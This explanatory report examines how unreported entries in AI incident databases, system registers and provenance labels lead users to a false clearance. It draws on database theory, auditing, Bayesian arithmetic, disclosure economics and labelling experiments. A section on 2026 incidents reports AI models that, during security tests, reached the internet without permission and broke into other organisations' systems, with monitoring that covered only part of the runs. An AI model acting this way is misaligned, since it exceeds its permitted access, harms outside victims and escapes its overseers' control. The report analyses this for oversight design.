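# How unreported entries undermine AI oversight that relies on registries

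## How checking against a registry works, and when a gap is silent

Much oversight of artificial intelligence relies on looking things up. A regulator, buyer or newsroom that has to judge a system, company or image checks it against a list that other people trust, such as a public register of AI systems or a database of past AI failures. Banks check customers against sanctions lists in the same way, and software engineers check components against catalogues of known security flaws. A *reference registry* is a list that others consult as the authority on which things exist, are permitted, are prohibited or have happened. Checking one takes little effort, and finding an entry usually settles the matter. When the search finds nothing, the person searching has to decide how to interpret the missing entry.

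Suppose a hospital wants software that reads chest X-rays and moves the urgent ones to the top of the radiologist's queue. Before signing the contract, the hospital's buyer searches a public database of AI incidents for the vendor and product names, finds nothing, and writes "no known incidents" in the procurement file.

Strictly, the search shows only that the database returned no entry for those terms on that day, a result called a *no match*. This is consistent with a product that has never hurt anyone, but also with one that missed several collapsed lungs at another hospital, where the staff blamed a tired radiologist, or told the vendor and nobody else. (A misspelt vendor name would also return nothing, though then the fault lies in the search and the database may have no gap.) The note in the file treats the search result as a fact about the product. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework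 for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the standing problems with AI incident data: analysts treat sparse or missing data as absence of harm. The paper's method uses an incident database only to set a lower bound, since the true amount of harm cannot be lower than the amount already recorded. For the hospital's product that bound is zero, which is uninformative because no product can have caused less than zero harm.

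A no match can still carry some information, and how much depends largely on the chance that a harmful product would have left an entry. That chance reflects the registry's *coverage*, the share of the things that belong in a registry that are actually in it. Computer scientists have a formal version. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, survey research on large collections of machine-readable facts, such as Wikidata. They compare the actual collection, *K*, with an ideal one, *Kⁱ*, that holds every true statement about the domain. For a query σ, coverage (they call it recall) is

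|σ(*K*)| / |σ(*Kⁱ*)|,

the number of statements the query finds, divided by the number it would find in the ideal collection. The formula assumes that the statements in *K* are themselves correct.

Coverage can vary widely with σ. Suppose a database holds 90 of the 100 incidents that involved consumer chatbots and 5 of the 50 that involved hospital software. Its overall coverage is 95 out of 150, or 63%, but its coverage for the buyer's query about hospital software is only 10%. A single published coverage figure could badly mislead the buyer, even if it is accurate.

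It can also be hard to define the denominator, the full set of entries a registry should contain. Razniewski and colleagues point out that an ideal list exists only where someone can say what belongs on it. That is easy for the member states of the United Nations but hard for Albert Einstein's hobbies. He played the violin, but it is unclear whether a complete list should include going for walks or eating chocolate. The boundaries of "AI incident" are also unclear, which makes it much closer to "hobby" than to "member state".

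A missing entry is a *silent gap* if the registry gives the user no sign of it, and a *declared gap* if the registry marks it as missing or unfinished, for instance with the line "report received, under review". A buyer who sees "under review" can call the vendor or wait, but a buyer who sees a blank screen has no reason to do either. Most large knowledge bases have silent gaps. A scientist may be absent, as Razniewski and colleagues put it, "without any indication that she or he is missing". They don't name a real example because whenever they did so in earlier papers, readers filled the gap.

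### Lists of the harmful and lists of the permitted

The harm a gap does depends on what the list records. Sanctions lists, incident databases and catalogues of security flaws record prohibited or harmful things. A missing entry in one of these leads to a *false clearance*, in which someone treats a thing as safe or lawful because a search found no match, when it should have been listed. The hospital's buyer runs this risk. The mistake also tends to go uncorrected, because people searching these lists generally hope to find nothing, and few recheck a result they wanted.

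Registers of licensed doctors, approved medicines or registered AI systems list what is permitted, so finding no match counts against the thing searched for, and a person with the power to refuse it will notice the omission at once. A pharmacist who cannot find a medicine on the approved list does not dispense it. If the omission was a clerical error, it harms the manufacturer, who has every reason to complain. The danger comes when nobody stops or notices the unlisted thing. An unregistered AI system can sort job applicants for years if no one asks the employer for its registration. An official who uses the register to find out which systems are in use, rather than to check one they already know about, will not find it there and, like the hospital's buyer, will get no sign that an entry is missing.

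AI governance has lists of both sorts, and several of them rest on the European Union's AI Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing, the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, and will take full effect in 2028. Its scope article, in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers who place systems on the EU market, wherever those providers are based. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) gives December 2027 as the new date for certain "high-risk" systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

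Four kinds of scheme matter most here:

- *Registers of AI systems and models.* A developer or a public body enters each system it offers or uses, with a description of its purpose. The EU database of high-risk systems is one such register, and some governments keep their own lists of the algorithms they use. These are lists of the permitted or declared.
- *Incident databases.* These collect reports of harm that involved AI. The two best-known public ones are the AI Incident Database, to which volunteers submit mostly news articles for human editors to review, and a monitor run by the OECD, the club of mostly rich economies, which uses language models to sort news reports. Both hold the harmful.
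- *Content provenance records.* A camera, an editing program or an image generator attaches a machine-readable record of a file's origin, and a viewer or a platform later checks for it. Xinhua reports that EU rules taking effect on 2 August 2026 require such markings on AI-generated images, video and audio. The lookup goes to the file itself instead of a central list, but a missing mark raises the same question as a missing entry: a viewer may take an unmarked picture for a photograph.
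- *Compute reporting.* Training the most capable AI models takes large numbers of specialised chips. Under a compute reporting scheme, the owners of such hardware, or the operators of data centres, would tell a government how much they hold and where. An owner who keeps quiet drops out of the total, and officials underestimate who could build a powerful model.

### Two readings of a missing entry

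The hospital buyer's note rests on an assumption that database theory has a name for. Two people can look at the same blank screen and draw different conclusions:

- *Closed-world reading:* the database has no incident for this product, so there was none.
- *Open-world reading:* the database has no incident for this product, so nobody can tell from it whether there was one.

Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, introduced the closed-world assumption to explain how computers that answer questions should treat statements they cannot prove. In his example, a traveller who finds no entry in an airline timetable for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse rightly concludes that the flight does not connect those cities.

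A smaller example from Reiter shows why designers want this reading. A table has four rows showing which of four teachers teach which of three students, and two of the teachers have a row with student B. Asked who does *not* teach B, most people would name the other two. Under ordinary logic, a query would return nobody, because the table contains no statement that a given teacher does not teach B, and a missing row proves nothing. To get the expected answer, the designer would have to list the eight pairings that do not hold alongside the four that do. In a database of realistic size, the negative facts would far outnumber the positive ones. The closed-world reading treats any fact not in the database as false, so the designer only has to store the true ones.

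Reiter wrote that the convention "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented". If the person who drew up the table did not know whether a certain teacher taught a certain student, leaving the row out would amount to denying it. Reiter thought that most applications met the condition of total knowledge. That was reasonable for the applications he had in mind, and Razniewski and colleagues offer similar ones: a company's database of its own orders and staff, or a university's record of its students, where nobody becomes a student without formally signing up.

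Being enrolled at a university means being on its roll, so a person who is not on it is not enrolled. Incidents are different because they happen whether or not a database records them. A collapsed lung can be missed without anyone filing a report. With a register of AI systems, the closed-world reading, which takes a missing entry to mean "no", is correct for the question "Is this system registered?" but only a guess for "Is there such a system in use?" The two questions are easy to confuse because a user answers both by typing a name into the same box.

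Adopting the open-world reading everywhere has a serious drawback, because no query can then return a plain "no". Razniewski and colleagues give the example of a search for Nobel Peace Prize winners who are not US citizens. It would have to come back empty, because the database might be missing each winner's US citizenship. A hospital that read its database this way could never clear a product by lookup, and would have to stop using the database for that purpose or quietly go back to treating no match as a "no". Much of the research they survey looks for a middle way, in which curators state that particular parts of a collection are complete. For example, an editor can record that Wikidata has every winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics. If the editor has good grounds for that statement, a user can safely read no match within that part as a "no", while the rest of the collection stays open.

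### Why entries go missing

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass to enter a public incident database. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise it as an AI failure, and a record of it must survive. The record must then reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition. The pass rates multiply, so if each filter let through four in five incidents, only about a quarter would reach the database (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26).

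For registries in general the causes come down to five, and they differ in who could have known about the gap.

An incident may be missing from a registry because the registry's rules exclude it. Suppose the X-ray software misses a collapsed lung and a radiologist catches the error in time. The AI Incident Database would accept this as a "near harm" event. It would not be a "serious incident" under the AI Act, because the Act's definition rests mainly on harm that has already occurred and leaves out near misses (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). A registry built from the Act's mandatory reports could therefore be complete by its own rules and still be useless to a buyer who wants to know about close calls. For false clearance, whether such an omission counts as a gap has to be judged by the user's question rather than the registry's rules.

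A gap can also arise when the rules cover a case but the person responsible for reporting it judges that they do not. Under the AI Act, a provider whose system falls within a listed high-risk area may conclude that it poses no significant risk and so is exempt from the high-risk duties. Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, notes that the July 2026 amendments still require providers to register such systems, with simplified information. An inspector can therefore find the entry and question the judgement. But a provider who decides that the system lies outside the high-risk areas altogether has nothing to register, and an inspector who relies on the database will not learn of the system or the decision.

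Many events go unnoticed. Automated monitoring misses failures even where engineers are watching closely. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Harm spread thinly over many people is even harder to notice. Mengesha and colleagues describe a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises residents of certain postcodes. No single applicant can afford to bring a claim, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

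Some incidents are missing from a registry because someone who knows about them conceals them. A vendor may settle a complaint on condition that the hospital keeps quiet, and an attacker who uses AI to break into a network won't report it. Concealment is the most obvious source of *selective omission*, where the missing entries differ from the listed ones, usually because the riskiest cases are the least likely to be reported. Selective omission can also happen without anyone hiding anything. According to Mengesha and colleagues, incident databases are more likely to record sudden, dramatic harm to well-resourced English-speaking victims, such as a chatbot's shocking reply that goes viral, than slow harm to people who are seldom heard. A user who assumes the missing incidents resemble the recorded ones will therefore misjudge them.

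Finally, an entry may be missing because the report has not yet been filed or processed. The AI Act allows 15 days for notification of most serious incidents, so a failure may be absent from the record for two weeks even if the provider complies fully. The registry's staff then need time to read, check and classify the report.

The people who run a registry know their own queue and exclusion rules and could declare both, but they cannot mark an event that nobody has told them about. They can require a response from everyone with a duty to report, even those with nothing to report. A required statement that there is nothing to report is called a *nil return*, and it separates "none" from "did not answer". The requirement exposes providers who forgot the duty or never heard of it. It is weaker against a provider who is hiding something, because that provider can sign a false return, though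 the signature may matter later in court.

### Why checking the entries cannot find the missing ones

Financial auditors face the same problem with a company's books. They test separately whether the entries are true (existence or occurrence) and whether any are missing (completeness). Under the PCAOB's *Evidential Matter* (1980), a standard that the US audit regulator inherited and kept until 2010, an auditor testing for existence picks items from the accounts and looks for evidence to support them. An auditor testing for completeness picks evidence that an item should be in the accounts and checks whether it is there.

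ACCA, an international accountancy body, teaches its students this using the example of a company's equipment register. An auditor who chooses machines from the register and looks for them in the factory will catch entries for machines that do not exist. To catch machines that the company left off the register, the auditor has to choose machines on the factory floor and look each one up in the register.

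Under current US rules, in the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, an auditor cannot detect omitted items by sampling recorded ones, and has to sample from a source that includes the omitted items. To look for unrecorded sales, the auditor can sample shipping documents, which are created when goods leave the warehouse, whether or not anyone booked the sale. To look for unrecorded debts, the auditor can sample payments the company made afterwards. Similarly, the editors of an incident database could verify every entry to a very high standard without learning any more about its coverage.

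A *completeness test* starts from things found in the world and checks whether they are in the list. The hospital's buyer could run a rough one using the fault logs kept by radiology departments at ten other hospitals with similar software. If those logs contain eight failures that meet the database's definition, and the database holds only one of them, the buyer has good reason to doubt that a no match in radiology means much. Eight cases from ten cooperative hospitals would not give a precise figure, and the hospitals with the worst records might have declined to share their logs.

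Professional auditors also get the direction wrong. In its reviews of audit firms, ACCA found that a common deficiency was sampling sales from ledger reports when auditors should have considered starting from sales orders or till rolls. One plausible reason is convenience, since the ledger is already in order and on screen, while the till rolls have to be found.

Asking the company does not solve the problem either. The PCAOB's *The Auditor's Consideration of the Completeness Assertion*, an interpretation issued in 1986 and since withdrawn, held that management's written assurance that nothing is missing is not sufficient evidence, even when combined with a favourable view of the company's internal controls. Auditors also had to run their own tests where they thought material omissions could exist. An AI vendor's statement that it has nothing to report is the same type of assurance. The interpretation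 also acknowledged that such tests are difficult in some businesses. A casino or a charity that takes most of its income in cash may have no shipping documents to sample, so the auditor may have to depend on how well the organisation controls the money as it comes in. Anyone testing an incident database is in much the same position when an X-ray was misread and no clinician wrote it down.

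## What a "no match" is worth

If the hospital's buyer did compare the radiology fault logs with the incident database, the result would be a rough coverage figure. Turning it into a judgement about the X-ray software takes two more numbers. Let *p* be the share of products of this kind that are bad, meaning that they have caused harm the database ought to record. Let *c* be coverage, here the share of bad products that have an entry, and let *f* be the rate of wrongful listing, the share of good products that have an entry anyway. The chance that a product is bad after a no match is then

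*p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The numerator is the share of all products that are bad and that a search fails to find. The denominator is the share of all products, bad or good, that a search fails to find.

In a hypothetical market of 2,000 products, 100 (5%) are bad, 1,900 are good, and the database never lists a good product by mistake (*f* = 0).

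| Coverage | Bad products with no entry | All products with no entry | Chance that an unlisted product is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 1,910 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 50 | 1,950 | 2.6% |
| 5% | 95 | 1,995 | 4.8% |

Before searching, the buyer should put the risk at 5%. A "no match" lowers it to about 0.5% if coverage is 90%, but leaves it almost unchanged if coverage is 5%. When bad products are rare and *f* is close to zero, multiplying the starting risk by 1 − *c* approximates the remaining risk. A buyer who would accept a 1% risk needs coverage of about 81%.

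The starting risk matters as much as the coverage. In a market where 30% of products are bad, a "no match" from a database with 90% coverage still leaves a risk of 4.1%. That is not far below the risk the buyer in the first market faces after a "no match" from a database that lacks 95% of the bad products.

Wrongful listing usually makes little difference. With 50% coverage, raising *f* from zero to 2% leaves the risk after a no match at 2.6%. It matters more when products are listed because of publicity rather than fault. If journalists write mostly about famous products, a database built from news stories might list 10% of the bad products and 10% of the good ones. A no match then leaves the risk at exactly 5%, because good and bad products are equally likely to be listed.

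The fault logs would not give *c* directly either. If the database holds one of the eight failures in the logs, it records about 12% of failures, but a product that has failed five times has had five chances to be entered. If those chances are independent, about 49% of such products would have at least one entry (1 − 0.875⁵). Independence is doubtful, because a vendor that persuades one hospital to keep quiet has probably tried the same with the others. In that case, the figure would be closer to 12%. Statisticians have better ways to estimate coverage, but those also rest on assumptions.

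Most users have no estimate of the database's coverage, meaning the share of bad products it lists. For a single search, they can use the average of the plausible values. A buyer who thinks coverage is equally likely to be 90% or 10% can use 50%. The average is less useful to a regulator who relies on the same database for the whole market, because the same coverage applies to every search and the errors don't cancel out. Of 100 bad products, the regulator will miss either 10 or 90.

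### When the worst cases are the missing ones

The formula so far treats all bad products alike. Suppose instead that of 100 bad AI systems, 80 are ordinary and 20 are evasive, meaning their makers work to keep failures off the record. The registry covers 95% of the ordinary systems and 10% of the evasive ones, so it lists 76 ordinary systems and 2 evasive ones. Its overall coverage is 78%, but 18 of the 22 bad systems it lacks are evasive.

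If these 100 are again the bad systems in a market of 2,000, a no match lowers the risk that a system is bad from 5% to 1.1%. The search removes nearly all the risk from ordinary bad systems, but the risk that a system is bad and evasive falls only from 1% to 0.94%. If an evasive system does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, a registry with 78% coverage lists the systems responsible for only 34% of the harm.

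Evasion is also likely to grow once a listing has consequences. A vendor loses little by appearing in an incident database used mainly by researchers. When hospitals start to reject listed products, the vendor can lose a contract over an entry, so it has more reason to pay for a confidentiality clause or describe a failure as user error. Suppose the vendors of 20 of the 80 ordinary systems become evasive for this reason. The registry now lists 57 of the remaining 60 ordinary systems and 4 of the 40 evasive ones, so coverage drops from 78% to 61%. Reliance on the registry has made the old estimate out of date, and anyone still using it will trust a "no match" too much.

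There is some precedent in insurance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, describes how insurers and policyholders who fear liability may prefer lawyers to safety engineers. They bury forensic findings that could be evidence of negligence, even though publishing them might prevent the next incident. It reports evidence of this in cyber insurance and predicts the same for AI.

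A developer may also keep quiet for competitive reasons. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models an AI laboratory that has verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to publish a warning. The warning helps outsiders defend themselves, which also benefits the laboratory because an accident would hurt the whole industry. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a rival who reads the warning may infer that it is falling behind and speed up its own research. A laboratory with a valuable lead has more to lose from this.

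Invented numbers that fit the model illustrate the effect. Suppose a published warning is worth 3.5 to a laboratory, preparing one costs anything from 0 to 10 with equal likelihood, and the rival speeds up after half of all warnings. An advanced laboratory that would lose 3 if the rival sped up has an expected loss of 1.5 from publishing, so it publishes only when preparation costs less than 2, which is 20% of the time. A less advanced laboratory that would lose only 1 publishes when preparation costs less than 3, or 30% of the time. Every published warning is true, yet the most advanced laboratories are under-represented. A modest subsidy for reporting would raise both rates in the same proportion, so the skew would remain, and the rival would speed up after a larger share of warnings.

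Ding offers no data on how often laboratories withhold findings. The direction of the skew also depends on whether the rival can still catch up. If the lead were insurmountable, news of it would discourage the rival, so advanced laboratories would have more reason to publish.

### When an incomplete registry is worse than none

A registry can do harm by displacing other checks. Without an incident database, the hospital's buyer might ring other radiology departments or try the software on old X-rays. Suppose that scrutiny of this sort catches a share *s* of bad products. Once the database exists, a search catches the share *c* that it lists. The no match on each of the others reassures the buyer, who looks at them less hard and catches only a share *s'*. The total share caught is

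*c* + (1 − *c*)*s'*.

The registry helps when this is larger than *s*, which rearranges to

*c* > (*s* − *s'*) / (1 − *s'*).

If a buyer catches 40% of bad products without a database (*s*) and 10% of the unlisted ones under the lighter scrutiny that follows a "no match" (*s'*), the database helps only when it covers more than one third of bad products. At 20% coverage, the buyer catches 20 of 100 bad products by searching and 8 of the other 80 through lighter scrutiny. The total is 28, compared with 40 without the database. At 60% coverage, the total rises to 64.

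If the buyer stays as careful after a "no match" as before, *s'* equals *s*, the threshold is zero, and even a nearly empty registry does no damage. If the buyer stops checking, coverage has to exceed *s*.

This simple model assumes that the buyer rejects every listed product, that the registry lists no good ones, that all bad products do equal harm, and that the lighter scrutiny catches every type of unlisted product at the same rate. It leaves out the time the buyer saves, which could go into examining something else. The values of 40% and 10% are invented, and experiments would be needed to measure how much people relax their scrutiny after a no match.

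The verdict can change if some systems do more harm than others. Suppose the hospital applies the same two rates of scrutiny with the registry that covers 95% of 80 ordinary systems and 10% of 20 evasive ones. The search and the lighter scrutiny together catch about 76 of the ordinary systems, up from 32 without a registry, but only about 4 of the evasive ones, down from 8. The registry's coverage is well above the threshold overall but below it for the evasive group. If an evasive system does more than about 10.6 times the harm of an ordinary one, the hospital would be better off without the registry, even though it covers 78% of all the systems.

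A registry needs fewer finished entries to break even if it declares its gaps. Suppose the database with 20% coverage has received reports about half of its 80 missing products and marks them as under review. If the buyer examines those 40 as carefully as they would with no database, they catch 16, and they catch another 4 by examining the other 40 less carefully. With the 20 that the search finds, the total is 40, the same as with no database.

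### When silence should count as bad news

In all these examples, a no match either lowered the estimated risk or left it unchanged. In a well-known economic argument, however, silence is bad news. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. The seller may say as little as he likes but cannot lie. If he says nothing, Grossman argues, buyers can reasonably conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples could have said "at least three" and got a better price.

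Suppose that every seller with 50 apples or fewer keeps quiet, and that each count from 0 to 50 is equally common. Buyers would then expect a silent seller's box to hold 25 apples and would pay for 25, so every seller with more than 25 would do better to speak up. Once they do, the average among the silent sellers drops to about 12, which gives those with more than 12 a reason to speak up too. This continues until only the seller with an empty box has nothing to gain by speaking up. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

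Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may report or conceal each one. The buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming the worst about anything withheld, and the salesman's best response is to reveal everything that matters. But Milgrom also shows that if the buyer can take in only a few facts, the salesman may report just the most favourable ones. A hospital with an hour to read a vendor's thick safety file is in the same position as that buyer.

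If unravelling worked for AI incidents, safe developers would prove that they were safe, buyers would assume the worst about the rest, and a law against lying would be enough without a duty to report. But the argument requires that developers know the facts, that buyers know they do, that buyers can check what developers say, and that disclosure costs nothing. Milgrom explicitly requires that the buyer be able to verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." He mentions the case in which the buyer cannot, but does not explore it.

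Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why company managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. One answer is that investors may not know whether a manager has any information to release. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) states the general point that unravelling fails when the audience is unsure how much evidence the sender has and the sender cannot prove a lack of it.

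Suppose that half of all apple sellers have never counted their apples and cannot prove it. A silent seller may be one of them, with 50 apples in his box on average, or may have counted and disliked the result. Given these incentives, sellers who know that they have about 41 apples or fewer keep quiet, and buyers value a silent seller's box at about 41 apples. A seller who knows that his box holds 5 gets the price of 41, because buyers cannot tell him from a seller who has not counted. If only one seller in ten had not counted, the figure would fall to 24. In Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, the threshold for disclosure likewise falls as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has received information.

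Unravelling is also harder to start in incident reporting than in the apple market. It starts when the seller with the best news discloses it, and a developer's best news is that nothing went wrong. An incident database has nowhere to record this unless developers are asked to file nil returns, which are reports that no incidents occurred.

Suppose there are 2,000 developers, of whom 100 have had an incident and half of those report it. Without nil returns, 1,950 developers are silent, and 50 of them, or 2.6%, have an unreported incident. If developers with nothing to report must file a nil return, and 95% of the 1,900 safe developers comply, only 95 safe developers are still silent. If the 50 with unreported incidents also stay silent, the chance that a silent developer has had an incident rises to 34%. Silence is then a bad sign, as Grossman and Milgrom would predict. But if all 50 file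 false nil returns alongside the 1,805 honest ones, the chance that a developer with a nil return has had an incident is 2.7%.

### A developer with a duty to report

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. These disclosures made it clearer how well the premises hold for AI developers.

The premise that the developer knows what happened did not hold in the best-known case, in which OpenAI's models got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own models on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. In late May, one OpenAI team had noticed models exchanging messages and reaching the internet without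 permission, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not see the significance of this. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not realise its test was connected to the breach until it contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials. For four days after Hugging Face's announcement, then, OpenAI did not know that it had this intrusion to report.

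Anthropic, another developer, took longer to find out. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that the company began only after OpenAI's announcement. The review found three break-ins, the earliest from April. The two victims Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed anything. The review's automated search missed some of the runs with internet access, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident among them, from January. An honest report from the company in early August would therefore still have omitted an incident.

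ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* notes that Meta made a similar admission after OpenAI's. These disclosures resemble unravelling, in which each announcement makes the companies that stay silent look worse. A simpler explanation in Anthropic's case is that the company learned what to look for from OpenAI's announcement.

Outsiders such as Dye are in a weaker position still, because they cannot tell whether a developer that has reported nothing has looked. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a study that applies criminology to AI agents, notes that the organisation running an agent also controls the records, the labels and the timing of disclosure. It adds that OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the training runs behind two reported cases. A developer can reduce the uncertainty by saying how it searched. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic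 scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had its Claude model review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, and found no further case of similar severity. This result is worth more than a report of "none" with no account of the search, though it depends on how well the scan and the model recognise a break-in.

A reporting duty can make ignorance more attractive. In California, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, so the deadline never begins for a developer that never looks for incidents. Grossman's model assumes that the seller knows how many apples he has. Newer work, such as *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023), treats what the sender learns as something the sender chooses, which fits a developer deciding how much monitoring to pay for.

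A regulator can often confirm a reported break-in with the victim, but it has no victim to ask when checking a statement that there were no others. The organisations that Anthropic reached could not have contradicted such a statement, because they did not know about the break-ins.

Disclosure also has costs. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarises the classic models, in which even a known cost leads senders to withhold news that falls below some threshold. But *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that full disclosure can survive positive costs, especially when extreme outcomes are fairly common, and that lower frictions generally bring more disclosure. A legal penalty for silence encourages disclosure, but only in proportion to the chance of discovery. A fine of $1 million with a one-in-ten chance of discovery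 has an expected cost of $100,000, which may be less than a hospital contract is worth.

With a legal duty, unlike with apples, there is also the question of whether the event is reportable at all. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts California, New York and Illinois as states that have enacted incident reporting for the most powerful AI models. California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Its clause on deceptive models, for instance, excludes behaviour in a test designed to provoke it and requires a materially higher risk of catastrophe. *Deviant Machines* concludes that nearly all the 2026 incidents it examines appear to fall outside the definition, but leaves the final answer to a proper legal analysis. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, likewise reports that the law did not cover the OpenAI case. OpenAI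 later asked the state to strengthen the law, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. A developer could therefore have known about such a break-in and told nobody without violating the California law.

The public cannot apply the theory to California's reports because it cannot see who has filed one. The reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public records requests. The office's first annual account to the Legislature is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's listing for *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Until then, a hospital that asks for a developer's reports will get the same answer whether the developer has filed five or none.

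## Experiments on how people and language models read a missing entry

Whether a registry does more good than harm depends partly on how much people relax their scrutiny when a search finds no match. Psychologists and political scientists have measured something similar. They show people a series of headlines or pictures, mark some as false or AI-made, and compare belief in the unmarked ones with that of a control group that sees no marks. A reader of an unmarked headline is in much the same position as the hospital's buyer whose search found nothing, since a fact-checker may have cleared the headline or never looked at it.

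### Headlines without a warning

After the 2016 US presidential election, Facebook began labeling some false news stories "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) asked how these warnings affected belief in false stories that had not been checked. They reasoned from Bayes' theorem that readers who think an unmarked story may have passed a check should believe it slightly more than they would if the warnings did not exist. They called this increase the *implied truth effect*.

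In the first experiment, 5,271 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw no warnings, and the other saw the "disputed" tag on six of the twelve false headlines. The tag lowered belief in the headlines that carried it by 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. Belief in the untagged headlines rose by 0.011 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.018), about equally for false and true ones. Both effects are small, perhaps because the tag was easy to overlook. Of the participants asked what a missing tag meant, 21.5% answered that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

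The second experiment used a red "FALSE" stamp across the picture, which was much harder to miss. In it, 1,568 people who said they were willing to share political content online reported whether they would consider sharing each of 32 headlines. One group saw no stamps, and another saw the stamp on 12 of the 16 false headlines. A third group also saw a "TRUE" stamp on 12 of the 16 true ones.

| Headlines participants would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
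|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |

Stamping some false headlines made people more willing to share the unstamped false ones. A missing stamp increased sharing about as much as an explicit "TRUE" stamp did. This effect disappeared in the third group, where a missing stamp could only mean that nobody had checked the headline. In this report's terms, adding the "TRUE" stamp turned a silent gap into a declared one. It also made participants less willing to share true headlines that the checkers had not reached.

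The participants who trusted unstamped headlines more had some reason to. The researchers had told them that fact-checkers had covered 75% of the headlines, and that in the "FALSE"-only group a headline found to be true would carry no stamp. Of the 20 unstamped headlines each person in that group saw, 16 were true, compared with 16 of 32 in the full set. The formula for a no match gives the same result. With half the headlines false and 75% coverage, the chance that an unstamped headline is false drops from 50% to 20%. The harm comes from the four false unstamped headlines, which gained trust because the other 16 were true. Afterwards, 38.3% of this group said that unstamped headlines had passed a check, which was true of 12 of the 20 under the rules they had been given. Only 6.3% wrote that an unstamped headline might be either checked or unchecked.

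As with the hospital's database, the warnings do net harm when coverage falls below a certain level. Pennycook and colleagues put that level at about one third of false headlines. The sharing figures in the table give 32%, and the accuracy ratings from the first experiment give 26%. Neither number generalizes well, because the researchers measured the effect with half or three quarters of the false headlines marked, and they note that it may shrink if readers believe that most headlines go unchecked. A reader who knows that fact-checkers check one story in a hundred has little reason to conclude anything from a missing warning.

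### Pictures without an AI label

Labels on AI-generated images could have a similar side effect, which researchers call *implied authenticity*. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) tested for this in April 2025 with 877 Instagram users in Germany. Each participant saw twelve imitation Instagram posts, mostly about politics, in random order. Six showed news photographs of real events, and six showed AI-generated or AI-altered images that had circulated on social media, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. A control group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images, picked at random, carried a label reading "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants rated whether the event in each picture had really happened.

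The labels lowered the perceived authenticity of the images that carried them, by 0.27 standard deviations for "AI-generated" (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.42) and 0.28 for "Misleading". Both drops equal about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ratings of unlabelled images rose by 0.057 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.014 to 0.100), or 0.019 on the same scale, about a fifth the size of those drops. The data are therefore consistent with either a trivial effect on unlabelled images or one more than a third the size of the effect on labelled images.

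False clearance happens only when the unlabelled picture is a fake, and the evidence for it is weaker. When Pawelczyk and colleagues analysed the two kinds of picture separately, the rise was statistically significant for authentic photographs (0.024) but not for AI images (0.011). The difference between the two was not significant either, and they say the study was too small to settle the matter. Much of the measured effect may come from people trusting real photographs more, which a labelling scheme should achieve.

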